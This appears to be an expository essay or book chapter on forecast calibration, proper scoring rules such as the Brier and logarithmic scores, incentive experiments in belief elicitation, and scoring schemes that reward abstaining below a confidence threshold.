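Gopalan and Hu give the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and getting wet is a loss of 0.9. If the chance of rain is p, the expected loss is 0.1 × (1 − p) with the umbrella and 0.9 × p without it. These are equal at p = 0.1, so carrying the umbrella is better whenever the chance of rain is higher than that. The same rule is best with any calibrated forecaster, even one who knows far less than he could. It rains on 20% of the days when he says 0.2, so someone with no other information can treat his figure as the true chance.

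Economists express this in terms of *swap regret*, which is how much a person could have gained by consistently replacing one of her actions with another. For example, she might find that she should have stayed home every time the forecast led her to go out. Forecasts are perfectly calibrated if and only if nobody who takes them at face value has any swap regret, whatever their options and payoffs. Bairaktari and colleagues trace this result to Foster and Vohra's 1997 work.

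Suppose a buyer trusts the person whose 0.9 answers were right 70% of the time, and pays $80 for a ticket worth $100 if such an answer is right. A hundred tickets cost him $8,000 and return $7,000, so he loses $1,000, or $5 for each of the 200 answers. At $50 each, the tickets would have been a good purchase at a probability of either 0.7 or 0.9. Her overconfidence harms only people whose decision depends on whether the probability is above or below some value between 0.7 and 0.9.

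Expected calibration error limits how much anyone can lose by relying on the forecasts. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, average swap regret is at most twice the error. Her error of 0.1 therefore means an average loss of at most 0.2 per decision, or $20 when the stakes are $100. Conversely, *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024) shows that one can always construct an agent whose swap regret equals the squared version of the calibration error, so any miscalibration would hurt someone.

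A person may care only about doing at least as well as she would by always taking the same action. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) summarizes a 2023 result by Kleinberg and others that trusting well-calibrated forecasts guarantees this, apart from a small loss proportional to the calibration error. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) notes that the guarantee can hold without calibration. A timid forecaster might give a 0.9 chance of rain whenever it is going to rain and 0.1 whenever it isn't. Following him is never worse than always taking the same action. But someone who cancels an event only if rain is at least 95% likely would never cancel, and would be caught out every time it rained.

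Bairaktari and colleagues also prove that, because errors in a sample can be so misleading, no measure of calibration can both limit the regret of everyone who takes forecasts exactly at face value and shrink to zero, as the sample grows, for every perfectly calibrated forecaster. One way around this is to consider only consistent shifts of actions upward or downward, but that misses a forecaster who is too extreme at both ends. They prefer to have the decision-maker round each forecast before acting on it. This seems better, since hardly anyone plans differently for a 68.37% chance of rain than for a 68% chance, and she can round without knowing how the forecaster goes wrong.

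Seidenfeld argues that grading forecasters on calibration encourages them to hedge in the short run. Suppose a forecaster has good evidence for a 0.9 chance of rain on five days and a 0.1 chance on five others, with the days independent of each other. If he reports these probabilities, his expected squared calibration error is 0.018. If he ignores his evidence about which days will be wet and says 0.5 on all ten, his expected error halves to 0.009, because the frequency of rain over ten days is easier to predict than the frequency over five. Grading him only on calibration therefore gives him a reason to hide evidence that, by Good's theorem, he had a reason to seek out.

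### Calibrated ignorance

Someone who knows nothing about a question can still be perfectly calibrated. Suppose a passer-by guesses each stranger's birthday by picking a date at random, and gives each guess a probability of 1/365. In the long run, one in 365 of his guesses will be right. This holds even if births cluster in certain months, since a random date is equally likely to match any birthday. A passer-by who knows the season each stranger was born in can pick a random date from that season, give it a probability of 1/91, and also be calibrated. So can a registrar who looks up the date and gives it a probability of 1. Calibration doesn't distinguish between these three people, though it does distinguish them from someone who picks a random date and gives it a probability of 0.9.

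Foster and Hart illustrate the same point with a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one, and another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps anyone plan a picnic. A third forecaster who said 75% before rainy days and 25% before dry ones would be miscalibrated but still much more useful than the one who says 50%, because anyone who noticed the pattern could correct his figures. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) likewise describes a slightly miscalibrated predictor that is more useful to decision-makers than the base rate.

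An agent with little evidence can therefore always give a calibrated answer if it knows the base rate. The passer-by, for example, knew how many days there are in a year. A newcomer to a town may not know how often it rains there, and the weather may change from year to year, so he seems to need some knowledge of the climate before he can be calibrated.

### Forecasting without knowledge

Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can become calibrated in the long run without knowing anything about the weather, provided he chooses his forecasts partly at random. They treat forecasting as a game against an opponent, called Nature, who chooses the weather to make the forecasts look bad. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule instead, the opponent can work out each forecast in advance. She can then make it rain whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and keep it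 dry otherwise, so the calibration error is at least 0.5.

The forecaster can avoid this by choosing his forecasts partly at random. The opponent may know his method and remember all his past forecasts, but she must choose tomorrow's weather before she sees his next random draw.

In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) give a short proof that this is enough. They fix the number of days and allow only the forecasts 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, so both players have a finite number of strategies. If the opponent had to reveal her strategy first, including the odds of any random choices, the forecaster could calculate the probability of rain each day, given the weather so far, and round it to the nearest allowed forecast. Over a long game, the frequency of rain on days with a given forecast would be close to that forecast, and his expected squared calibration error would be at most 1/k. But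 by the minimax theorem, in a finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss, it makes no difference which side must reveal its randomized strategy first. So the forecaster must also have a randomized strategy that keeps this expected error at 1/k or less without knowing the opponent's strategy, whatever it is.

The proof shows that such a strategy exists but does not construct one. Foster and Hart note that some of the known procedures are extremely simple. In one, the forecaster tracks, for each forecast value, how many more or fewer rainy days there have been than the forecasts implied. If there have been 6 too many rainy days when he said 0.4 and 3 too few when he said 0.5, he now says 0.4 with probability 1/3 and 0.5 with probability 2/3.

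The opponent wants to increase the sum of the squares of these totals, now 36 + 9 = 45. If she knew the forecaster was about to say 0.4, she would make it rain, which would raise the surplus at 0.4 to 6.6 and the sum by 7.56. If she knew he was about to say 0.5, she would keep it dry, and the sum would grow by 3.25. Since she doesn't know which he will say, rain increases the sum by only 0.69 on average and a dry day by 0.62. Rain makes the record at 0.4 worse and the record at 0.5 better, and a dry day does the reverse. The forecaster uses only his own record to set the odds so that these effects almost cancel.

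### What passing a calibration test proves

Good calibration over a long run is therefore not evidence of expertise. Foster and Vohra say in their 2011 review that this criterion could not distinguish someone who knew no meteorology from someone who knew the probabilities that govern the weather. Stricter tests don't solve the problem. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showed in 2003 that a forecaster who knows no meteorology can still be calibrated on any countable collection of subsequences of days, including every subsequence that a computer program could pick out from the past weather and the forecasts.

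Sandroni then generalized the result to other kinds of tests. If a test ends after a finite number of days and is very likely to pass anyone who states the true probabilities, whatever those are, then someone who knows only how the test works can also be very likely to pass it. The reason is easiest to see for a one-day test. It has to pass a forecaster who says 0.2 if that is the true chance, and one who says 0.8 if that is, so it ends up passing nearly everyone. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) surveys the many later results of this type.

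Theorists have designed tests that are harder for ignorant forecasters to pass, but these have drawbacks. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, construct a test that true experts are likely to pass and that ignorant forecasters cannot reliably pass. According to Foster and Vohra, it uses what the forecaster would have predicted if the weather had been different, which few real forecasters could supply. Another test by Olszewski and Sandroni rejects the ignorant forecaster in a finite time, but this may be extremely long. Fortnow and Vohra considered how much calculation bluffing requires. They designed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, a problem with no known efficient method.

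The most practical answer is to compare forecasters. Al-Najjar and Weinstein showed that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify that expert within a fixed time. Foster and Hart recommend judging experts by the Brier score. A forecaster who ignores weather patterns cannot lower that score merely by being calibrated.

Failing a calibration test is still informative, despite the results on bluffing. A forecaster who learns the outcome each day cannot blame persistent miscalibration on the difficulty of his subject, since he could have avoided it without knowing anything about the subject. Someone who answers a series of questions without learning whether he was right can still blame the difficulty, because the randomizing procedure requires a record of past outcomes.

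### How well calibrated people are

Weather forecasters in the United States are the standard example of good calibration. They routinely announce probabilities, such as a 30% chance of rain in Denver, that are personal judgments, though they may take a computer's output into account. Dawid cites a 1977 study by Murphy and Winkler as showing that experienced forecasters are, on the whole, well calibrated. He adds that someone who gave the long-run frequency of rain every day would also be calibrated. The finding therefore shows that these forecasters don't claim more than they know, but not how much they know.

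Other people do worse. Dawid contrasts the weather forecasters with the subjects described by the psychologists Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, also in 1977, some of whose answers were poorly calibrated. The political scientist Philip Tetlock found much larger errors when he compared pundits' ten-year forecasts from between 1985 and 2005 with what happened. Foster and Vohra quote his figures for two groups, optimists he called "boomsters" and pessimists he called "doomsters":

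| Group | Examples of scenarios | Average stated probability | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boomsters | The Dow Jones index at 36,000, peace in the Middle East | 65% | 15% |
| Doomsters | The breakup of Canada, Nigeria or India | 70% | 12% |

The optimists gave their scenarios a 65% chance on average, but only 15% of them happened. If both groups had said 15% every time, each would have been within three percentage points of the actual rate for its scenarios.

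Seidenfeld's warning about connected questions applies here, since one war or financial crisis can settle many such forecasts together. But an unusually bad or good period should have made one group's forecasts look accurate, and both groups greatly overestimated the chance of dramatic change. A more serious reservation is that the figures cover the optimists' rosy scenarios and the pessimists' bleak ones, where each group would probably exaggerate most. The figures should therefore not be taken as typical of expert judgment, and Tetlock found that experts who draw on many perspectives are better calibrated than those who see everything through one big idea.

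The difference between the weather forecasters and the pundits may be partly due to feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained and can correct himself within a season, whereas a pundit who makes ten-year forecasts may finish his career with only a few results to learn from. Comparing the two groups can't establish that feedback matters, because they also differ in their subject and in what their audiences reward. A pundit who predicts the breakup of Canada probably gets more attention than one who says, correctly, that countries rarely break up.

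## Why proper scoring rules reward an honest report of uncertainty

Suppose a television station wants its pundits to stop exaggerating and offers them a bonus for good forecasts. It can't base the bonus on calibration alone, because a pundit could earn it by giving the base rate every time, or by hiding evidence, as in Seidenfeld's example. The station needs a formula that scores each stated probability once the outcome is known, and that gives a pundit his best expected score when he states the probability he believes.

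A formula that grades probabilities in this way is called a *scoring rule*. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule *proper* if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's actual credence, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse one. The expected score is weighted by the forecaster's own credence, so the definition doesn't require anyone to know the event's true probability.

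Only a strictly proper rule always gives an honest report a higher expected score than any other report. Suppose a pundit earns a point whenever the outcome he called more likely occurs. If his credence in an election victory is 0.6, he expects 0.6 points whether he says 0.6 or 0.99. This rule is proper, because he can't expect to score higher by misreporting his credence, but it gives him no incentive to say 0.6 rather than 0.99.

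### The Brier, logarithmic and linear scores

The best-known strictly proper rule is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If a forecaster states a probability q, his score is (1 − q)² if the event occurs and q² if it doesn't, and lower is better. If his credence is p, his expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Multiplying out the left side gives p − 2pq + q², and adding and subtracting p² gives the right side. The term p(1 − p) doesn't contain q, so the forecaster's report doesn't affect it. The term (q − p)² is zero if he reports his credence and positive otherwise.

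With a credence of 0.6, an honest forecaster expects a score of 0.24. Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007) calculate in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that if he says 0.65 instead, his expected score worsens slightly, to 0.2425. It worsens to 0.33 if he says 0.9, and to 0.40 if he claims certainty. Understating his credence can worsen his expected score just as much as overstating it, since saying 0.3 also gives him 0.33.

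The *logarithmic score*, which dates back at least to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good, is also strictly proper. In the version where lower is better, the forecaster loses −ln q if the event occurs and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. His expected loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is smallest at q = p. With a credence of 0.6, he expects to lose 0.673 if he is honest and 0.984 if he says 0.9. If he says 1, his expected loss is infinite, because he thinks there is a 40% chance of an infinite loss.

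The two rules can therefore rank people differently. Suppose one person is certain about 100 claims and wrong about one of them, while another gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 every time. The first has the better average Brier score, 0.01 against 0.04. Under the logarithmic score, the second has an average loss of 0.223, while the first has an infinite loss because of her one mistake.

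The simpler *linear score* rewards exaggeration, even though it gives higher scores to reports closer to the outcome. A forecaster who reports probability q scores q if the event occurs and 1 − q if it doesn't. If his credence is p, his expected score is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which equals (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q. When p is above 0.5, this increases with q, so he should report 1. Someone who is 51% sure and someone who is 99% sure would both claim certainty, and their listeners couldn't tell them apart.

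| Report, when the credence is 0.6 | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected logarithmic loss (lower is better) | Expected linear reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.673 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.984 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.40 | infinite | 0.60 |

Both strictly proper rules also work for questions with many possible answers. The Brier score adds up the squared errors over all the options, while the logarithmic score uses only the probability given to the correct one. A passer-by who spreads his credence evenly over 365 possible birthdays has a Brier score of 0.997 whatever the actual date. If a friend tells him the birthday is in autumn, he can spread his credence over 91 dates, which improves his score to 0.989. If he instead puts all his credence on 30 September, his expected score is 1.98, about twice as bad. Learning the season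 changes his logarithmic loss more visibly, from 5.90 to 4.51.

### Where proper rules come from

There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and they all have the same geometry. This geometry is easiest to see when higher scores are better, so we negate the Brier score, which makes 0 the best possible result. If a forecaster with credence p reports 0.9, his expected score is p times his score if the event occurs plus (1 − p) times his score if it doesn't. The graph of this expected score against p is a straight line, and every other report has its own straight line.

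At each credence, the best expected score he can get is the height of the highest line. The curve that runs along the tops of these lines can only bend upward, which makes it *convex*. If the rule is strictly proper, the line for a report of 0.9 touches the curve at a credence of 0.9 and lies below it everywhere else. The same is true of every other report, so each line is a tangent to the curve.

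For the Brier score, the curve is G(p) = −p(1 − p), which is 0 at both ends and −0.25 at p = 0.5. At a credence of 0.6, the curve is at −0.24 and the tangent drawn at 0.9 is at −0.33. The gap of 0.09 is the expected score that a forecaster with a credence of 0.6 loses by reporting 0.9 instead of 0.6.

The construction also works in reverse. Take any smooth curve G that bends upward everywhere, with slope G′, and define

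score if the event occurs = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q)

score if it doesn't = G(q) − qG′(q)

These are the heights of the tangent at credences of 1 and 0. Each tangent touches the curve at one point and lies below it elsewhere, so the resulting rule is strictly proper. With the Brier curve and a report of 0.9, the formulas give the correct scores, −0.01 and −0.81. The lines of the linear score don't fit this pattern, because they all cross at a credence of 0.5, and at any other credence the highest line is the one for a report of 0 or 1.

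*Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy with characterizing proper rules in general in 1956, for questions with finitely many answers. Leonard Savage developed the theory in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery later proved a version that also covers continuous quantities such as tomorrow's temperature.

Since any such curve rewards honesty, the demand for honesty doesn't settle which rule to use. The rules differ in how heavily they penalize particular errors, because each in effect averages over decisions with different thresholds for acting. Their common weakness is that they penalize small lies only slightly, because a tangent to a smooth curve stays very close to it near the point of contact. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who reports a probability 0.1 away from his true belief expects to lose only 0.01.

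### Knowledge as well as honesty

A pundit who honestly reports that he has no idea gets the best score he can expect given what he knows, but he can expect a better one if he learns something first. Suppose his credence is 0.6, and a day's research would move it to 0.9 or 0.3 with equal probability. His expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.24 without the research and 0.15 with it, the average of 0.09 and 0.21. As in Good's theorem on free evidence, learning helps because the best expected score is a convex function of credence when the sign is flipped so that higher is better.

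The Brier score shows the separate contributions of honesty and knowledge once there is a record of forecasts. Group the forecasts by stated probability. If the event occurred in a share s of the cases in a group with a stated probability of q, the group's average score is s(1 − s) + (q − s)², by the same algebra as before. Averaging over the groups, and writing o for the share of all cases in which the event occurred, gives

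average Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome uncertainty

The *calibration error* here is the average of (q − s)², so it squares the gaps, whereas expected calibration error averages their absolute values. *Resolution* is the average of (s − o)², and it is large if the forecasts separate cases where the event is common from those where it is rare. *Outcome uncertainty* is o(1 − o), which depends only on the events.

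The person in the earlier example gave 100 answers at 0.9, of which 70 were right, and 100 at 0.6, of which 60 were right. Her calibration error is 0.02. Overall she got 65% right, so her resolution is 0.0025 and the outcome uncertainty is 0.2275. Her average score is 0.02 − 0.0025 + 0.2275, or 0.245. If she had said 0.65 every time, she would have scored better, at 0.2275. She had some sense of which answers were more likely to be right, but her overconfidence raised her score by eight times as much as that sense lowered it. Saying 0.7 instead of 0.9 would have improved her score to 0.225.

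Foster and Hart's town, where it rains every other day, shows the opposite case, in which knowledge counts for more than calibration:

| Forecast before rainy days / dry days | Calibration error | Resolution | Outcome uncertainty | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 75% / 25% | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecasters in the first and last rows are both perfectly calibrated, but the one who knows the pattern scores 0, while the one who doesn't and always says 50% scores 0.25. Even the timid forecaster in the middle row does four times better than that. Resolution alone doesn't guarantee a good score, however. Someone who got the pattern backwards and said 0% before every rainy day would have a resolution of 0.25 and the worst possible score, 1.

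The Brier score also removes the incentive to hide evidence in Seidenfeld's example. The forecaster expects a Brier penalty of 0.09 if he reports his credences of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 if he says 0.5 every day.

Outcome uncertainty makes it hard to compare forecasters who face different questions. Someone who always says 1% in a desert where it rains on 1% of days will have an average Brier score of about 0.01, while someone who always says 50% in Foster and Hart's town will average 0.25, even though neither knows anything beyond the base rate. Meteorologists try to correct for this with *skill scores*, which measure how much a forecaster improves on a reference forecast, typically the base rate. For the Brier score, the skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the reference score.

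Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even if the underlying rule is proper. Suppose it rains in a town on 10% of days, and the station grades a single forecast by the ratio of its Brier score to that of a reference forecast of 0.1. The forecaster has a credence of 0.5 in rain. If he reports 0.5 and the day is dry, his Brier score of 0.25 is 25 times the reference score of 0.01, which makes his skill score very poor. He would maximize his expected skill score by reporting about 0.012. The benefit of misreporting becomes negligible when the station averages the scores over many independent forecasts before taking the ratio, and it disappears if everyone answers the same questions and the station compares their Brier scores directly.

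### The argument from accuracy

Some philosophers also use scoring rules to measure how far an agent's credences are from the truth, even when no examiner or employer is scoring the agent. This gives an argument for coherence that doesn't depend on betting.

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in a claim A and 0.6 in its denial. Her total Brier score is 0.4² + 0.6², or 0.52, whether A is true or false. If she gave each a credence of 0.5, her score would be 0.50 either way. She doesn't need to know whether A is true to see that 0.5 and 0.5 are closer to the truth. This literature says that they *dominate* her credences.

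We can see why this happens by plotting her credence in A on one axis and her credence in not-A on the other. The truth is at one of two corners, (1, 0) or (0, 1), and coherent credences lie on the straight line between them. Her credences are at (0.6, 0.6), off the line, and the nearest point on the line is (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from her point to either corner is the squared distance to the line, 0.02, plus the squared distance from there to the corner, 0.50. Moving to the line therefore brings her closer to both corners.

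Predd and colleagues give a less symmetrical example, restated here in terms of rain. One forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to heavy rain tomorrow and 0.9 to any rain. A rival gives 0.95 and 0.55, which is incoherent because heavy rain can't be more probable than rain. The first forecaster gets the lower, and therefore better, score in all three cases: 0.17 against 0.205 if it rains heavily, 0.37 against 1.105 if it rains lightly, and 1.17 against 1.205 if it stays dry.

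De Finetti began this line of work with the Brier score, and the philosopher James Joyce used it in 1998 in what he called a nonpragmatic vindication of the laws of probability. Predd and colleagues prove that any incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that scores better however things turn out, and that no coherent set has an alternative that scores at least as well in every case. The theorem covers a finite number of claims and holds for every continuous, strictly proper rule that adds up the scores for each claim. *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) explores ways to extend it.

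The second half of the theorem shows that the argument can do little to support the norm that confidence should match evidence. The dogmatist who gives a claim 0.999 without evidence is coherent, so no other credences dominate his. If the claim is true, he scores almost 0, while someone who gave 0.5 to both the claim and its negation scores 0.50. If it is false, he scores almost 2. Whether he does well depends on a fact he has no evidence about. By his own credences, he expects a score of about 0.002. Because the scoring rule is proper, he also expects any other credence to score worse, so he reports 0.999 honestly and sees no reason to change it.

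The credences that dominate an incoherent pair can exclude the ones the evidence supports. Suppose the woman with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A knows that A has a chance of 0.6, so her only mistake is her credence in not-A, which should be 0.4. The coherent credences that dominate hers all give A a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 don't dominate hers, because they score 0.72 if A is false, which is worse than her 0.52. They do have the best expected score when it is calculated from the chance she knows, 0.48 compared with 0.50 for an even split. But using the chance in that calculation already assumes a norm like Lewis's Principal Principle. The accuracy argument is therefore a good reason to avoid incoherence, but the case against the dogmatist requires a different argument.

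### When the score pays for something else

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, an agent that cares only about its expected score does best by reporting honestly. But a pundit who earns more from attention than from the station's bonus will keep exaggerating. The incentive can also fail in less obvious ways when people convert scores into money or prizes.

Suppose the station pays $100 × (1 − Brier score), and a pundit has a credence of 0.8 in an event. If he says 0.8, he receives $96 if it happens and $36 if it doesn't, for an average of $84. If he says 0.7, he receives $91 or $51, for an average of $83. He gives up $1 on average to raise his worst result by $15, which someone who dislikes risk may well accept. For example, if the value of money to him is proportional to its square root, he should say about 0.74, and his listeners would then think he was less sure than he is.

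A contest that rewards only the best score can encourage people to exaggerate their confidence. Suppose 100 people forecast ten independent events, all know that each event has a probability of 0.9, and only the person with the best total Brier score wins a prize. If everyone says 0.9, they tie, and each has a 1% chance of winning the draw. If one person instead says 1 every time, she beats the other 99 if all ten events occur, which has a probability of 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Her expected Brier score worsens only from 0.09 to 0.10 per event, but she is 35 times as likely to win. The winner of such a contest may therefore be someone who exaggerated and was lucky.

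The organizer can avoid this by paying each person according to her own score instead of her rank. To deal with risk aversion as well, Hossain and Okui (2009) propose paying people in chances of winning a fixed prize, in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*. The respondent wins if her error, measured by a rule such as the Brier score, is smaller than a random number. If that number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a Brier score of 0.04 gives her a 96% chance of the prize. Since she either wins the prize or doesn't, she does best by maximizing her chance of winning, and an honest report does that regardless of how she feels about risk.

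### Testing the incentive on people

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether the binarized rule makes people honest. They told undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a random draw would select a red urn rather than a blue one, such as 3 in 10. The students then stated the probability that the selected urn was red, for a chance at an $8 prize. The right answer was the number on the screen, so a wrong one couldn't be due to bad reasoning about evidence. Each student did this in ten rounds, and in each round made two more guesses after seeing balls from the selected urn.

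The experimenters told everyone that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning. Groups of about 60 students differed in how much else they learned about the payment. Some saw the exact chances of winning for every report they considered. Others also had a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning for any belief and report. The table gives the share of first guesses that differed from the stated chance.

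| What the students knew about the payment | All rounds | Stated chance of 50% | Other stated chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| Exact chances and a calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| A verbal description of the procedure | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| Only that accuracy pays best | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |

Seeing the incentives in detail made the students less honest. When the stated chance was something other than 50%, more than half of their reports were false, and the false reports tended to be shifted toward 50%. Without the details, this tendency disappeared. Another group started without the details but saw after each round what chance of winning they had earned. The share of their reports that were false rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

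Many of these false reports probably occurred because the rule barely penalizes small departures from the truth. A student who believes there is a 0.8 chance that the urn is red has an 84% chance of winning if she says so, and 83% if she says 0.7. Saying 0.7 also raises her chance of winning if the urn is blue from 36% to 51%. One participant explained that he stayed close to 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up. The experimenters measured students' attitudes to risk separately and found that they did not predict who gave false reports, although his explanation sounds like risk aversion. Danz and colleagues attribute roughly a quarter of the false reports on chances other than 50% to difficulty in combining the two chances of winning, which the calculator removed. They attribute another 37% to other features of the incentives, and the rest to the task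 itself.

In a further test, they dropped the question about beliefs. They told 162 people that a red ticket would count with a probability of 20% or 30%, and that otherwise a blue one would. They then asked them to choose among the pairs of winning chances that the binarized rule offers. Most did not choose the pair with the best overall chance. At 20%, about half chose a pair whose two chances were closer to equal. Since there was no belief to misreport, this is strong evidence that people don't value the incentives as the theory assumes.

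The effect might have been limited to numbers shown on a screen, whereas most uses of scoring rules involve opinions whose correct value nobody knows. Danz and colleagues checked this by repeating an earlier study of competition with 142 students, who stated their chances of coming first in a group of four at adding numbers. When the students were not given details of the incentives, men put their chance of winning about 15 percentage points higher than women with similar results did. When they were given the details, the gap was 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A researcher who had only the second set of answers would have concluded that men and women were equally confident.

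*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the pull toward the middle, but it reanalyzes the original data and so is not an independent test. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, used other participants to compare two incentive schemes with asking people without rewarding accuracy. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of their work, neither scheme made reports more accurate on average, and the binarized rule led to systematically larger errors than asking without a reward. An earlier comparison, *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021), also found no difference in average accuracy when the experimenters gave people the probabilities to report.

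The mathematics concerns an agent that maximizes its expected score, so these experiments don't count against it. But they do show that a strictly proper rule is not enough to make people honest, especially for small sums. An experimenter could withhold the details of the payment and just assure people that honesty pays, which gave the best results in Pittsburgh. But then people are honest because they trust her or have no reason to lie, not because of the formula. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about this approach too, because incentives ought to work when people understand them.

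Another approach makes the best choice more obvious. In a method by the economist Edi Karni, the respondent chooses between a bet on the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning the same prize. In the "clock" version, the lottery's chance of winning rises until she prefers the lottery to the bet, and the chance at that point reveals her credence. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* reports that, when enough participants are naive about the incentives, the clock version is more accurate than asking them to declare a number.

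Danz and colleagues also suggest asking for less precision. A researcher who only needs to know which outcome a person thinks most likely can ask for that outcome and pay if it occurs. If her theory predicts different behavior above and below a credence of 0.3, she can ask only which side of 0.3 the person is on, and make a wrong choice more expensive. Someone with a credence of 0.8 then gains nothing by shading it to 0.7, because both lead to the same answer. Only people whose credence is close to 0.3 would find the choice difficult, and their mistakes matter least.

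## When "I don't know" scores better than an answer

The student who wrote "30 September" on her exam paper had nothing to lose, because a wrong date and a blank both earned zero. If the examiner deducts points for wrong answers, a student who is unsure enough does better to leave a blank. Whether she answers then shows whether her credence is above or below a threshold.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If she has a credence of p in her best answer, her expected score for giving it is

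p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero when p(1 + L) is greater than L, so she should answer only if p exceeds the threshold

t = L/(1 + L)

| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score at a credence of 0.6 | At 0.8 | At 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.50 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, she should answer however unsure she is. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, she should leave a blank even when she is 80% sure. A much smaller penalty is enough to deter blind guesses. Any penalty above 1/364 of a point makes guessing a birthday at random worse than leaving a blank, and after the friend's remark about autumn, the penalty has to be above 1/90 of a point.

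The examiner can lead the student to the same choices without deducting points, by awarding t points for a blank and none for a wrong answer. The student then compares an expected score of p for answering with a certain score of t for leaving a blank. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) converts the first version to the second by multiplying every score by 1 − t and then adding t. At a threshold of 0.75, scores of 1, 0 and −3 become 1, 0.75 and 0. Because every score is converted in the same way, the better choice stays the same.

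People may treat the two versions differently, although the arithmetic gives them no reason to. Prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, holds that losing a point feels worse than failing to gain one. *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* applies the theory to exams. Its three experiments tested whether the framing of the scores changed how certain participants said they would need to be before answering a question on an imagined test.

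### Coverage and error

A student who leaves more blanks makes fewer mistakes but also gives fewer right answers. Suppose she is well calibrated and faces 100 questions. Her credence is 0.95 in her answers to 40 of them, 0.8 in her answers to another 30, and 0.3 in her answers to the last 30.

| Which questions she answers | Right | Wrong | Share of answers that are wrong | Score if L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
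|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 surest | 38 | 2 | 5% | 38 | 36 | 32 | 20 |
| The 70 surest | 62 | 8 | 11% | 62 | 54 | 38 | −10 |
| All 100 | 71 | 29 | 29% | 71 | 42 | −16 | −190 |

The engineer C. K. Chow analyzed this trade-off in 1970 for machines that recognize patterns, such as printed characters. A machine with a *reject option* can pass a doubtful character to a person instead of naming it. Chow showed that the machine should reject a character whenever the probability of its most likely reading is below some threshold. No other policy makes fewer errors while rejecting the same share of characters.

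Chow also related errors to rejections. When the threshold rises slightly above t, the answers that drop out each had a probability of about t of being right, so dropping each one removes about 1 − t errors on average. At a low threshold, most of the dropped answers would have been wrong, but at 0.9, raising the threshold loses nine right answers for every error avoided. The student removes 21 errors by dropping her 30 least certain answers, but only 6 by dropping the next 30. If a machine's probabilities are correct, its designers can work out its error rate from how often it rejects at each threshold, without checking any of its answers.

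Machine learning researchers now study this problem as *selective classification*. They call the share of questions a system answers its *coverage*, and plot the error rate among those answers against coverage. They often start from the error rate a user will tolerate instead of from a penalty. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv described a method that uses a sample of labeled examples to find a suitable confidence threshold for answering. They tested it on a standard image-recognition task that counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the system's top five guesses. They could guarantee an error rate of 2%, with 99.9% probability, while the system still answered almost 60% of the time.

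Coverage and the share correct also determine whether answering was worthwhile overall. In the version that pays t for a blank, Moon gives the average gain over leaving everything blank as

coverage × (share correct − t)

where the share correct is taken over the answered questions only. With a threshold of 0.75, the student who answers her 70 surest questions gains 0.7 × (0.886 − 0.75), or about 0.095 points per question. If she answers all 100, she loses 0.04.

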